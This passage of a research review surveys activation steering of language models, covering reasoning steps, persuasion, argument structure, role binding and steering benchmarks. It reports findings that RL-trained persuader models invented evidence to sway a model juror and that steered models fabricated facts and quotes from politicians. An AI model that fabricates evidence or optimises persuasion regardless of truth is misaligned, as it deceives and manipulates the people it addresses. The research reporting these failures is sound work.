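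For each candidate that did, they subtracted the average activation of the candidates that made none from its own. They sorted the situations into eight or ten groups by the model's activation just before the step, and kept four to eight typical directions per group. When the model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the method finds the most similar group, picks one of its directions at random and adds it to the model's activation until the step is complete.

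The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. With four attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. Of the alternatives, the table shows only the best in each case. They were varied prompts, a mixture of the weights from before and after reasoning training, and two ways of making the sampling more diverse.

| Model | One attempt: unsteered | Best alternative | Steered | Four attempts: unsteered | Best alternative | Steered |
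|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.1% | 50.3% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 75.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.6% | 69.7% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each but count for half of the average. On one of them, the 4B model's score with four attempts at each problem rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, a difference of four problems. The gain on OlympiadBench was smaller, from 83.4% to 86.4%, but more reliable because that benchmark has 675 problems. Steering also improved results on science, programming and common-sense questions, although all the directions came from mathematics.

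Zhang and colleagues found that steering outperformed varied prompts and other sampling methods, including when they allowed more attempts. They report no test with random vectors, but assigning directions to the wrong groups lowered the four-attempt score by up to 5% in relative terms, so it matters which direction the method applies in each situation.

The edit is puzzlingly small, however. The directions have length 1 and the strength is at most 1, while the vectors that worked best for tense and aspect in the older Qwen2.5 7B were at least 100 times as long. Either Qwen3 is unusually sensitive at these points, or the published formula leaves out a scaling factor. Testing a random vector of the same length would be a useful check here too.

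The method changes which step the model takes next, so it probably changes some inferences. The gain does not come from longer reasoning, since on one benchmark the steered 1.7B model wrote 3.6% fewer tokens than the unsteered one. But Zhang and colleagues kept only situations in which the unsteered model had produced at least one useful next step among its 32 candidates. The directions therefore make good steps more likely in situations similar to ones where the model could already find them, but they are not evidence that steering can supply an inference the model would never have drawn.

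## Can steering control persuasion that depends on reasoning?

A persuasive text can change in several ways, and most of them have little to do with reasoning. Take this short argument:

> Because many people work all week and Saturdays are crowded, the library should open on Sundays. Sunday staff would cost more, but the council has a surplus.

The claim is that the library should open on Sundays. Two premises support it, the cost of staff counts against it, and the surplus answers that objection. These links of support and attack make up the argument's structure. Here is the same argument with one thing changed at a time:

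| Change | New version |
|---|---|
| Tone | Folks work all week and Saturdays are a zoo, so come on, open the library on Sundays! Sure, staff would cost more, but the council is rolling in money. |
| Strategy | A girl on our street has never been inside the library, because her mother works all week. Open it on Sundays, for her. |
| Structure | Because many people work all week and Saturdays are crowded, the library should open on Sundays. The council has a surplus, but Sunday staff would cost more. |

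The version with a new tone keeps every link in the argument. The version with a new strategy appeals to emotion and drops most of the premises. The last version only swaps two clauses, but the swap leaves the objection about cost unanswered.

The effect of a persuasive text depends on the reader. Someone who works all week may agree with all four versions, while the council's treasurer may agree with none.

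Han and colleagues doubted that their method could handle persuasion involving logical reasoning. They presumably meant argument structure, since such methods control tone best. A search of arXiv found no study that steers the argument structure of persuasive text. The available evidence covers strategy, stance, effects on readers, and how models respond when someone argues with them.

### Probes for strategy and success

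Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed conversations. One probe predicted whether the persuasion succeeded, and another whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o generated the training conversations, with about 100 examples per class.

The success probe worked best around the turns where people or models usually say yes or no, so it may mostly detect agreement. In conversations between AI models, it reached a perfect AUC on the second-to-last turn. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, its AUC peaked around the middle. In one conversation, the probe's score rose again after a clear refusal, when the speakers wished each other a nice day.

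The strategy probe's performance is harder to judge because the labels themselves are doubtful. A human annotator and GPT-4 agreed on strategies with a kappa of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore compared the mix of strategies that the probe found at each turn with the mix found by GPT-4.1 Nano. The probe's mix was closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than the mix Llama gave when asked directly. But this comparison doesn't show whether the probe and GPT-4.1 Nano agreed on individual messages, since two judges can each call half of the messages emotional and still disagree about every one.

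Even a perfect strategy probe would not detect how an argument is structured. A scoring guide in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) groups statistics, "therefore" and "if X then Y" together as logos, so the library argument would probably get the same score whether or not it answered the objection.

Jaipersaud and colleagues did not steer with their probes, so the results show at most that strategy is decodable.

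### Steering strategy and stance

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) come closest to testing whether steering can control strategy. They steered Llama 3.1 8B in negotiations over second-hand goods. Their steering vectors were differences between the mean activations for counter-offers or polite bargaining and those for neutral messages. To choose the layer, they estimated where swapping activations would most change the model's preference between a suitable and an unsuitable next word. This pointed to layers 2 and 4, much earlier than in most of the studies of logic.

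Steering produced more indirect requests than a prompt that asked for the same behaviour (37% compared with 24%) and fewer direct ones (19% compared with 30%). The average improvement in price was 0.52% with steering and 0.40% with the prompt, a difference of 18 cents on an item listed at $150.

Steering therefore changed the model's politeness a good deal but barely affected the outcome. "Could you perhaps do $120?" is more polite than "I'll pay $120", but it gives the seller no new reason to accept. Chebrolu and colleagues also steered emotional conversations, where the model sometimes showed warmth that didn't fit or invented an unrelated story. They explain that a fixed vector contains a direction but no information about when it is appropriate. This would be a worse problem for argument structure, because a reply has to address the specific objection.

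In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models adopt 14 styles, including "persuasive and socially influential". They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which picks sparse autoencoder features based on a description of the desired behaviour. The models had to explain their answers to 171 exam questions. Averaged over all styles, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% correctly when the prompt asked for the style and 46% when steered. Coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5.

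The persuasive style lowered accuracy less than most styles did, with 61.4% of answers correct. But exam questions offer little opportunity for persuasion, so this is a test of style. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to steer reasoning, since the edits that changed the model's style also made it worse at explaining things.

Stance is easier to change. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes adding a partisan direction to a model's activations on 150 prompts about contested issues, at 15% to 30% of the activation's length. Some policy conclusions flipped, while other answers kept their content but took on the style of one political camp. To support its new positions, the model sometimes attributed invented statements to real politicians.

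These results can depend heavily on the settings. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), the best setting for political leaning in Gemma 2 2B had a win ratio of 0.74, while the medians for different design choices were between 0.38 and 0.52.

A few studies try to isolate stance or strategy. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) steers features for policy positions separately from features for formal or institutional language, which is a sensible way to avoid confusing stance with tone. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) found two groups among highly assertive texts and removed a vector for each. Removing the emotional vector worsened predictions of assertiveness broadly, whereas removing the logical one mainly affected logically assertive texts. This suggests partly separate representations. However, the study had only 25 highly assertive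 texts, and "logical" meant evidence, statistics and facts, which a text can contain without supporting its conclusion.

### When the model is the audience

If models responded to the structure of the arguments they read, this would at least show that they represent it. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark of 19,492 fallacious arguments against the correct answers to about 1,950 factual questions. Each argument uses one of ten fallacies. A model is tested only on questions that it first answers correctly, and only if it keeps its answer when shown the false claim without an argument. It then reads up to three fallacious arguments, and its score is the share of cases in which it never switches to a wrong answer.

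Larger models resisted fallacies better, with average scores of about 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and 77% for Llama 3.1 405B. The type of fallacy mattered even more. The largest Llama resisted circular reasoning in 93% of cases but resisted equivocation, where a word changes meaning partway through an argument, in only 29%.

Some flawed arguments may fool models because of the invented facts they contain rather than their structure, since the programs that wrote the arguments were also given invented facts. A model that believes such a fact and draws the conclusion that follows from it is reasoning correctly from a fact it shouldn't have believed. The check with the bare claim doesn't rule this out, because that claim comes without evidence. A better control would present the same invented facts in a valid argument.

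Shen and colleagues also applied a version of the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B. In the two failures they illustrate, the model changed its answer from oxygen to silicon for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, and from Qatar to Brazil for the host of the 2022 World Cup. Words like "None" and "neither" ranked highest in layers 20 to 25, and the wrong answer ranked highest after that. The researchers call the middle stage a "cognitive void" in which the model can't reconcile its stored knowledge with the text it was given.

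Two examples are far too few to support a general three-phase account, especially when both were chosen because the model failed. The questions were also multiple choice, where "none" and "neither" are plausible answers, so these words needn't be a sign of conflict. Nobody edited the activations to test whether the supposed void influenced the answer.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, did make such edits. Their models also answered multiple-choice questions, with or without a passage arguing for a wrong option. In Llama 3, one attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect. It copies whichever option it attends to, and persuasion works mainly by redirecting its attention. Restoring only this head's original attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, and restoring its whole output raised it by 47.

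A single feature of the options' activations redirects the attention. Earlier heads write this feature after attending to keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues could move the model towards any option by setting the feature directly. They found similar mechanisms in four model families.

Reasoning plays little part in this account. Small corrections to the weights of these heads, trained on emotional appeals and appeals to credibility, raised accuracy on logical appeals by between 8.5 and 45.2 points, depending on the model. Logical appeals apparently work on these models in much the same way as the other kinds.

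Persuasion doesn't depend entirely on keywords. Replacing the names of the wrong answers with descriptions ("the Father of History" for Herodotus) reduced the share of successful appeals in Llama from 47% to 34%. The same head also helped models change their answers when new evidence justified it. It seems to be a general mechanism for choosing options that both good and bad arguments can influence. It is unknown whether anything similar happens when a model writes its own argument.

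### An argument as a tree

To steer structure, one first needs a way to write it down. Lei and Huang (2024), in *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree*, turn a text into a tree with connecting words at the branching points and pieces of text at the ends. The first sentence about the library becomes:

```
because (causal)
├── the library should open on Sundays
└── and (conjunction)
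    ├── many people work all week
    └── Saturdays are crowded
```

The method searches the sentence's constituency tree from the top for words on a fixed list, which covers ten relations such as cause, contrast and condition. When it finds a listed word, it takes the text on either side as two branches and repeats the search inside each. The resulting tree is then given to a language model both as a table in the prompt and as a learned vector among the input embeddings.

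The tree records which relations a writer asserts, whether or not they hold, so "Because the council has a surplus, Saturdays are crowded" also gets a causal node. This is deliberate because a fallacy often consists of a "therefore" that the content doesn't justify, and the language model is supposed to detect the mismatch. But if the writer leaves out "because" and puts the premises in separate sentences, the link disappears from the tree even though the argument is the same.

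In the models that Lei and Huang trained, adding the trees raised F1 by up to 3.45 points for detecting fallacies and up to 6.75 points for classifying them. Not all of these gains mean much. On a dataset about climate change, two models with trees found 100% of the fallacies, but their precision and accuracy were both 69.17%, the same as a program would get by calling every text a fallacy. The gain looks more real on a set of question-answer pairs, where Llama 2's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 82.4%.

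The tree would give steering a target that a program can check, much as a parse tree does. The target would be crude, since a model could meet it by putting "because" between unrelated sentences.

### Does information or structure persuade people?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how AI persuades people. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers prompted the models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, moral reframing or presenting facts and evidence. They measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group.

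Telling the model to provide information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than that basic prompt. Across strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all conditions.

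When models made more claims, those claims also tended to be less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the false claims don't seem to explain why the model was more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing.

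This looks like a win for information over structure, but the study can't really separate them. It counts claims without recording what each one supports. A model that gives 25 facts in favour of a policy has usually also given 25 premises, and perhaps answered a few objections on the way. It could be that the sheer number of facts impresses people, or that some of the facts happen to answer the doubts they had. Only the second explanation requires a good argument. (The models are also dated. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI now does better than human experts.)

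Using the effect on the audience as the target would be risky in any case. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models to argue for conviction in historical criminal trials to a juror played by another model. The models were rewarded only for shifting the juror's belief and for correct formatting. With a stubborn juror, Qwen3 8B's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six.

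In a separate analysis, Wei and colleagues found that appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts in belief, as were misrepresentation and pressure. A steering vector made by subtracting a model's activations on unconvincing texts from its activations on convincing ones would probably contain some of each.

### An experiment on argument structure

A direct test would keep the facts fixed and vary only the links between them. Researchers could write several hundred pairs of short arguments like the two versions about the library's budget. Both arguments in a pair would contain the same sentences, but only one would answer the objection.

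The best place to record the activations is probably just after the objection, before the model begins its reply. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the edit the same and varied only the source of the activations, in three models and four kinds of task. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour. This fits the finding that an edit for tense has to come just before the verb.

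The steered model would then argue about new topics from a given list of facts. Suppose the list says that the council has a surplus and that the library has thick walls. The surplus answers an objection about the cost of staff, and the walls answer one about noise. A vector that only makes "but" more likely could produce "Neighbours fear the noise, but the council has a surplus". Steering would count as controlling structure only if the model picked the right fact for both objections more often than it does without steering, while keeping the same tone and number of claims.

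Human readers who don't know which texts were steered should judge this. A language model could help by identifying each passage's claim, the basis for it and the kind of reasoning that connects them, using a scheme like the one in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026). The comparisons should include a random vector of the same length, a vector made only from connecting words, and the prompt "answer the objection". The prompt may well work better than steering, since current models can answer objections when asked. To leave room for improvement, the unsteered model should be one that often ignores objections.

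The same pairs of texts could also be used to answer the question the political experiments left open. Half of the readers would get the version that answers the objection, and half would get the version that doesn't. Both versions would contain the same facts. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference would require about 2,450 readers per version.

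## What kind of representation would these tasks need?

A vector that changes the tense of one sentence also changes the tense of many others. But the change that turns "dog bites man" into "man bites dog" depends on which two nouns are swapped. If models represent roles in a certain way, simple algebra makes this difference precise.

### Labels and roles

Role binding is the representation of which item fills which role. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a model that only added up word vectors could not tell them apart. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 and which McCoy and colleagues use in their work on symbolic structure, solve this by multiplying. Each word (the filler) has a vector $f$, and each role has a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table that contains every number in $f$ times every number in $r$.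 The sentence is the sum of these tables:

$$h = f_{\text{dog}} \otimes r_{\text{agent}} + f_{\text{bites}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{man}} \otimes r_{\text{patient}}.$$

The agent is the one who acts, and the patient is the one it happens to. Suppose that "dog" is $(3, 1)$ and "man" is $(1, 2)$, and leave out the verb. If the agent role is $(1, 0)$ and the patient role is $(0, 1)$, the agent's vector fills the first column of the table and the patient's vector fills the second:

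| | Agent column | Patient column |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Man bites dog | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Change needed | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |

In general, the change from the first sentence to the second is

$$(f_{\text{man}} - f_{\text{dog}}) \otimes (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}}).$$

The change that swaps the subject and object depends on the two nouns. If "cat" is $(0, 3)$ and "boy" is $(2, 2)$, adding the change from "dog bites man" to "man bites dog" to "cat bites boy" gives $(-2, 4)$ and $(4, 1)$, neither of which represents "boy" or "cat". The change from "man bites dog" back to "dog bites man" also has the opposite sign, so if a set of examples contains every pair of nouns in both orders, the changes cancel out and the difference in means is zero. If dogs always bite men in the examples, the difference isn't zero, but it only works for dogs and men.

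By contrast, if a sentence has a tense role, changing the present to the past adds the same vector, $(f_{\text{past}} - f_{\text{present}}) \otimes r_{\text{tense}}$, whatever the other words are, so a difference in means finds it.

But a single edit can still swap the nouns in every sentence, if it is a matrix instead of a vector. In the example, it just exchanges the two columns. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the general form is

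$$h' = hS, \qquad S = I - (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})(r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})^{\top}.$$

$S$ swaps the agent and patient roles and leaves the verb's role unchanged. It contains no information about nouns, so it works for any noun.

### Do models bind roles this way?

All of this assumes that a model's activations resemble a sum of tensor products. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested the assumption on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained vectors for the words and roles, and a linear map $W$ from the sum of tensor products to the model's activation at the full stop. The result explained over 60% of the variance in three language models, including GPT-OSS 20B, and over 90% in models built to produce sentence embeddings. (The role swap is still a linear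 map after $W$, as long as $W$ preserves the information in the table.)

The fit also predicted the effects of changing activations. Zhang and McCoy gave the models "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and copied in activations from a prompt that began with "the linguist" instead. They then repeated the experiment with activations calculated from the difference between "actor" and "linguist" in the subject role. The effects of the two edits correlated at more than 0.999 across layers and positions.

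This is weaker support for shared roles than it seems. In the copying experiment, each word vector had 128 numbers, more than the 82 words in the sentences, so $W$ could give every combination of word and role its own arbitrary vector. The fit would be just as good if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had nothing in common, in which case a matrix that swaps roles could not extend to new words. Better evidence comes from an exploratory test in which Zhang and McCoy left some combinations out of training and the fit extended to them. However, their edits replaced one subject with another, which is simpler than swapping roles, and every sentence had the same structure.

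Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, describe a mechanism that needs no multiplication because it spreads the binding over several tokens. For the text "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo.", they propose that the activation at "Ann" is a vector for the name plus a tag, and that the activation at "Rome" contains a matching tag. "Bob" and "Oslo" have a second pair of matching tags. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the bindings by adding the difference between the two names' tags to the activation at one name and subtracting it from the activation at the other.

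Here the change no longer depends on the names, so fixed vectors are enough, but the vectors added at the two positions must be opposites. Adding the same vector to every token would not change the bindings, just as it does not change the distances in a parse tree.

In a third account, attention itself does the binding. According to *Attention as Binding* (2025), a token's key acts as its role, and the value that attention copies acts as the filler. This works best if the role vectors are nearly at right angles and attention concentrates on a few tokens. Steering a relation would then mean changing what an attention head attends to, as Sun, Kong and colleagues did in their experiments on persuasion.

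### A test with doctors and nurses

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) looked for agent and patient directions in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters: Qwen3.6 27B and two versions of Gemma 3. The sentences used noun pairs such as doctor and nurse in several constructions, including active and passive, so word order alone didn't reveal the roles. At the end of the sentence, a probe identified a given noun's role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. A probe trained on some noun pairs and tested on another pair was only 28% accurate.

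That fits the algebra, since a direction that depends on "doctor" and "nurse" should not help with "teacher" and "student". But a probe using such a direction should be about 50% accurate. A probe that is wrong 72% of the time is picking up something systematic, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the way they set up the test.

They also tried steering with a difference in means for one noun, computed at the end of the sentence. The difference varied a lot with the choice of examples, and steering with it did not change the answer to questions like "Who treated someone?" The tensor-product account predicts a nonzero difference for a single noun, so this result is mild evidence against the account, or a sign that a few dozen examples were too few.

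A second direction came from the gradient of the answer, which is the change to the activation that most favours one noun over the other as the next word. In Gemma 3 12B, pushing along this direction changed the log-odds of the noun by +0.94 one way and −0.99 the other, compared with −0.01 for a random vector. It could therefore make the model name the doctor, but it didn't change the model's use of the roles any more than pushing towards a noun that wasn't in the sentence did.

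This null result has two problems. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether their edits were strong enough by exchanging the components for the two nouns, and the models' answers hardly changed, so all the edits may have been too weak. They also measured binding by the change in the gap between sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the doctor is acted upon. If the model reads roles out linearly, a fixed vector shifts both kinds of sentence by the same amount, so the gap stays the same even if the direction is right. A matrix that swaps the roles would be a fairer test.

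### Features that go round in circles

A difference in means can also vanish for features other than roles. Zhang and McCoy point to work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on features that are not one-dimensional, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The seasons are a simpler example. Suppose spring is at $(1, 0)$, summer at $(0, 1)$, autumn at $(-1, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -1)$. The changes from each season to the next are $(-1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which add up to zero. Adding a fixed vector can't move every season to the next one, but multiplying by a matrix that rotates every point by 90 degrees can.

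### Unreliable vectors for simple traits

Based on the algebra, anyone can run a check before steering by subtracting the activations for each pair of examples and seeing whether the differences point the same way. They should for tense but not for role swaps.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector was a difference in means over 250 pairs. Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the resulting vector. Behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer, and steering moved fewer of their answers in the wrong direction. Overall, steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets.

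A second predictor was how well the examples separate along the steering vector. If the positive and negative examples have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and variances $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ along it, the separation is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

With means of 1 and −1, a variance of 0.25 gives $d' = 4$ and almost no overlap, while a variance of 4 gives $d' = 1$ and a lot of overlap. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ were easier to steer.

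Both are correlations across behaviours, and maximising agreement would be the wrong goal. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more, but the vectors steered no better. The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in quite different directions (average cosines between prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. This supports Braun's conclusion that the problem is how the model represents a behaviour, which a single direction may approximate badly.

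These were multiple-choice questions, whereas *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered free-text summaries written by 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Fixed vectors controlled topic, sentiment and readability well. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised the sentiment score (on a scale from −1 to 1) from −0.08 to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. A prompt asking for optimism raised it to 0.27. In larger models, prompting was about as effective as steering.

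But strengths above 2 damaged the text. The models first invented facts to fit the requested tone and then began to repeat words. The invented facts are the more worrying failure for steering reasoning, because a fluent argument from a made-up premise is hard to spot. Switching the vector off whenever the activation was past the average positive example reduced the damage but weakened the control. The best compromise was a moderate strength combined with a prompt.

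### What different edits can express

A matrix can swap roles, but logic also requires detecting when the same word fills two roles. "All dogs are animals" and "all animals breathe" support a conclusion because they share the term "animals". In a tensor-product representation, any linear function of the activation adds up a separate number for each combination of word and role, so it can't depend on whether two roles have the same word. To detect the match, the model has to multiply parts of its activations with each other, as attention does when it compares tokens. Once it has done so, steering with a vector can use the result, but an edit that changes how premises combine has to be nonlinear or act before that comparison.

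| Edit | Formula | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | $h + \alpha v$ | The same change in every sentence, such as a new tense |
| Gated vector | $h + g(h)\,v$ | The same change, but only where the activation calls for it, or with a sign that the activation sets (as in K-CAST) |
| Linear map | $h + \alpha W h$ | A role swap for all nouns, or a turn around a circle |
| Learned function | $h + F(h)$ | A change that depends on how parts of the activation relate (as Abstractors can make) |
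| Edit per position | $h_i + F_i(h_i)$ | Different changes to different words, such as opposite tags |

This order is only rough. A gated vector can switch off abruptly, which a linear map can't do. But it moves the activation along a single line, so it can't swap roles for all nouns. The choice of position is separate from the rest, since each $F_i$ could be as simple as a constant. LM-Steer's linear map acts after the last layer, which is too late for a role swap.

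More flexible edits also have drawbacks. A linear map on 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, so it needs more data to fit than a vector does. An edit that can compute anything could also produce the answer itself, making it unclear what the model contributes.

### Following the gradient of a classifier

K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, developed for combining several styles, is a learned function of the activation. It uses a small neural network with two hidden layers that classifies activations by style. To steer, it computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the network's average score for the unwanted styles minus its average score for the wanted ones, and moves the activation downhill:

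$$h' = h - \alpha \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h).$$

If the classifier were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and the method would reduce to adding a constant vector. A nonlinear classifier's gradient can vary with the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each positive or negative depending on the term in one of two premises, and the classifier's score for "the terms match" is their product. At $(2, -1)$, the gradient is $(-1, 2)$, and a step with $\alpha = 1$ leads to $(1, 1)$. At $(-2, 1)$, the gradient is $(1, -2)$, and a step of the same size leads to $(-1, -1)$. Both steps raise the score from −2 to 1, but they are opposites, so no single constant vector could produce both.

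Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debate styles, including reductio (showing that a claim has absurd consequences) and shifting the burden of proof. They steered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters towards one, two or three styles at a time, and measured success with another classifier on the final layer. By this measure, K-Steering beat contrastive activation addition in 14 of 15 comparisons. For single debate styles in Llama 3.2 3B, K-Steering raised the probability of the target style by 0.56, while contrastive activation addition raised it by 0.02.

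The measure is biased towards K-Steering, though, because the second classifier has the same design as the one whose gradient K-Steering follows. A language model that read the texts preferred K-Steering in 10 of 15 cases, but random choices would favour it at least that often 15% of the time. These were also the cases with the largest differences according to the classifier. When Oozeer and colleagues steered all layers at once, K-Steering won two of six comparisons, tied two and lost two. So a nonlinear edit may help when it acts on one layer, but these experiments don't show that it can control anything a fixed vector can't. The debate styles are also only labels, and a text can sound like a reductio without containing that kind of argument.

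### AxBench and its prompting baseline

Most steering papers choose their own behaviours and measures. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares a dozen methods on the same 500 concepts per setting, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A model answers ordinary instructions while a method steers it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, and the answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 1.2, and an answer that gets 0 on any criterion scores 0 overall.

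Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, prompting scored 0.894 at steering, differences in means 0.239, sparse autoencoders 0.165 and probe directions 0.098. Yet the same probe directions detected the concepts with an AUC of 0.940, so a concept that is easy to decode can again be hard to control. Most of these concepts are close to single words or topics, the kind a fixed vector should handle best.

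Later methods have closed the gap. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to generate a steering vector for each prompt. This network, a copy of the language model without its later layers, takes a description of the target, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and attends to the language model's activations for the user's prompt. It produces one vector, which the method adds at every position of layer 20.

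On 500 descriptions that were not in the training data, a simpler version that reads only the description scored 0.373 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.633 with Gemma 2 9B. The full version, which also reads the prompt's activations, scored 0.608 and 0.934, and prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. Some of the full version's gain may come from its extra parameters rather than from adapting to the prompt, but the gain is large for an edit that is still the same at every token.

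The next table compares methods on concepts from the training data, with new instructions. The last two rows come from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which trained vectors to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| HyperSteer, one layer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
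| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained gated vectors, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The constant vectors in the fourth row score three to four times as high as a difference in means, though they are just as rigid apart from acting on every layer. The poor results in the original benchmark therefore come more from how people compute fixed vectors than from the limits of fixed vectors themselves. Gating adds a smaller improvement for topics and other labels.

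Other recent results also depend on tuning. LoRA fine-tuning of Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.64 in the original benchmark but 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which also reports 0.867 for a new method, the shift adapter. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines with a steering strength chosen separately for each feature. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), a gradient-based edit scored 0.950 when steering towards one level of a scale of learning goals, compared with 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. None of these scores measures syntax or inference.

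### Leaving the structure to the model

Steering may not need richer edits at all. A person who asks for a sonnet doesn't specify what happens at each word, and a capable model works that out from the instruction. If a vector could put the model into the state that the instruction produces, later layers and tokens would produce the structure. Steering would then only have to set a label for which instruction to follow. In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, a vector did something similar when it made a model start with "To", which set off its reasoning.

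Heyman and Vandeputte provide the best support for this view. They let a model answer with an instruction in the prompt, ran the same answer through the model without the instruction, and subtracted the activations. The result is the edit that the prompt makes. It was strong at some tokens and nearly absent at others, unlike a constant vector. They imitated it with

$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)\, z,$$

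where $z$ is a trained direction, and $w$ and $b$ determine from the activation how strongly to steer each token. Constant vectors trained to match the prompt's effect came surprisingly close as well. Even when they were wrong at the layer of the edit, the activations in later layers moved closer to those that the prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the steering to the right tokens.

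They also tested format instructions, such as writing a given number of sections, which are closer to structure than topics are. The table shows how often the answers followed the instruction, averaged over four models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | One layer | Every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 14% | 55% |
| Gated vector | 62% | 68% |

The rate was 10% without steering or an instruction, and 72% with a written instruction. A constant vector in one layer had almost no effect, although the same kind of edit works for tone. Gating the vector made it effective, presumably because a new section has to begin at particular points and nowhere else. Adding a gated vector in one layer to the written instruction raised the rate to 88%, but somewhat reduced coherence for most of the models.

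These results only partly support the objection. For several types of instruction, training hardly brought the edited activations closer to those that the prompt produced, so a single direction was not enough to capture what the prompt does. Five of the twelve types also need an argument, such as the number of sections, which one vector per type cannot specify, and a parse tree would be a far longer argument. The model would also have to be able to follow the instruction already, in which case writing it in the prompt is easier.

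HyperSteer might get around the missing argument, because it computes its vector from a written description, which could in principle be a tree. It is unknown whether one vector can carry that much detail. On descriptions it had not been trained on, HyperSteer did worse than putting the description in the prompt.
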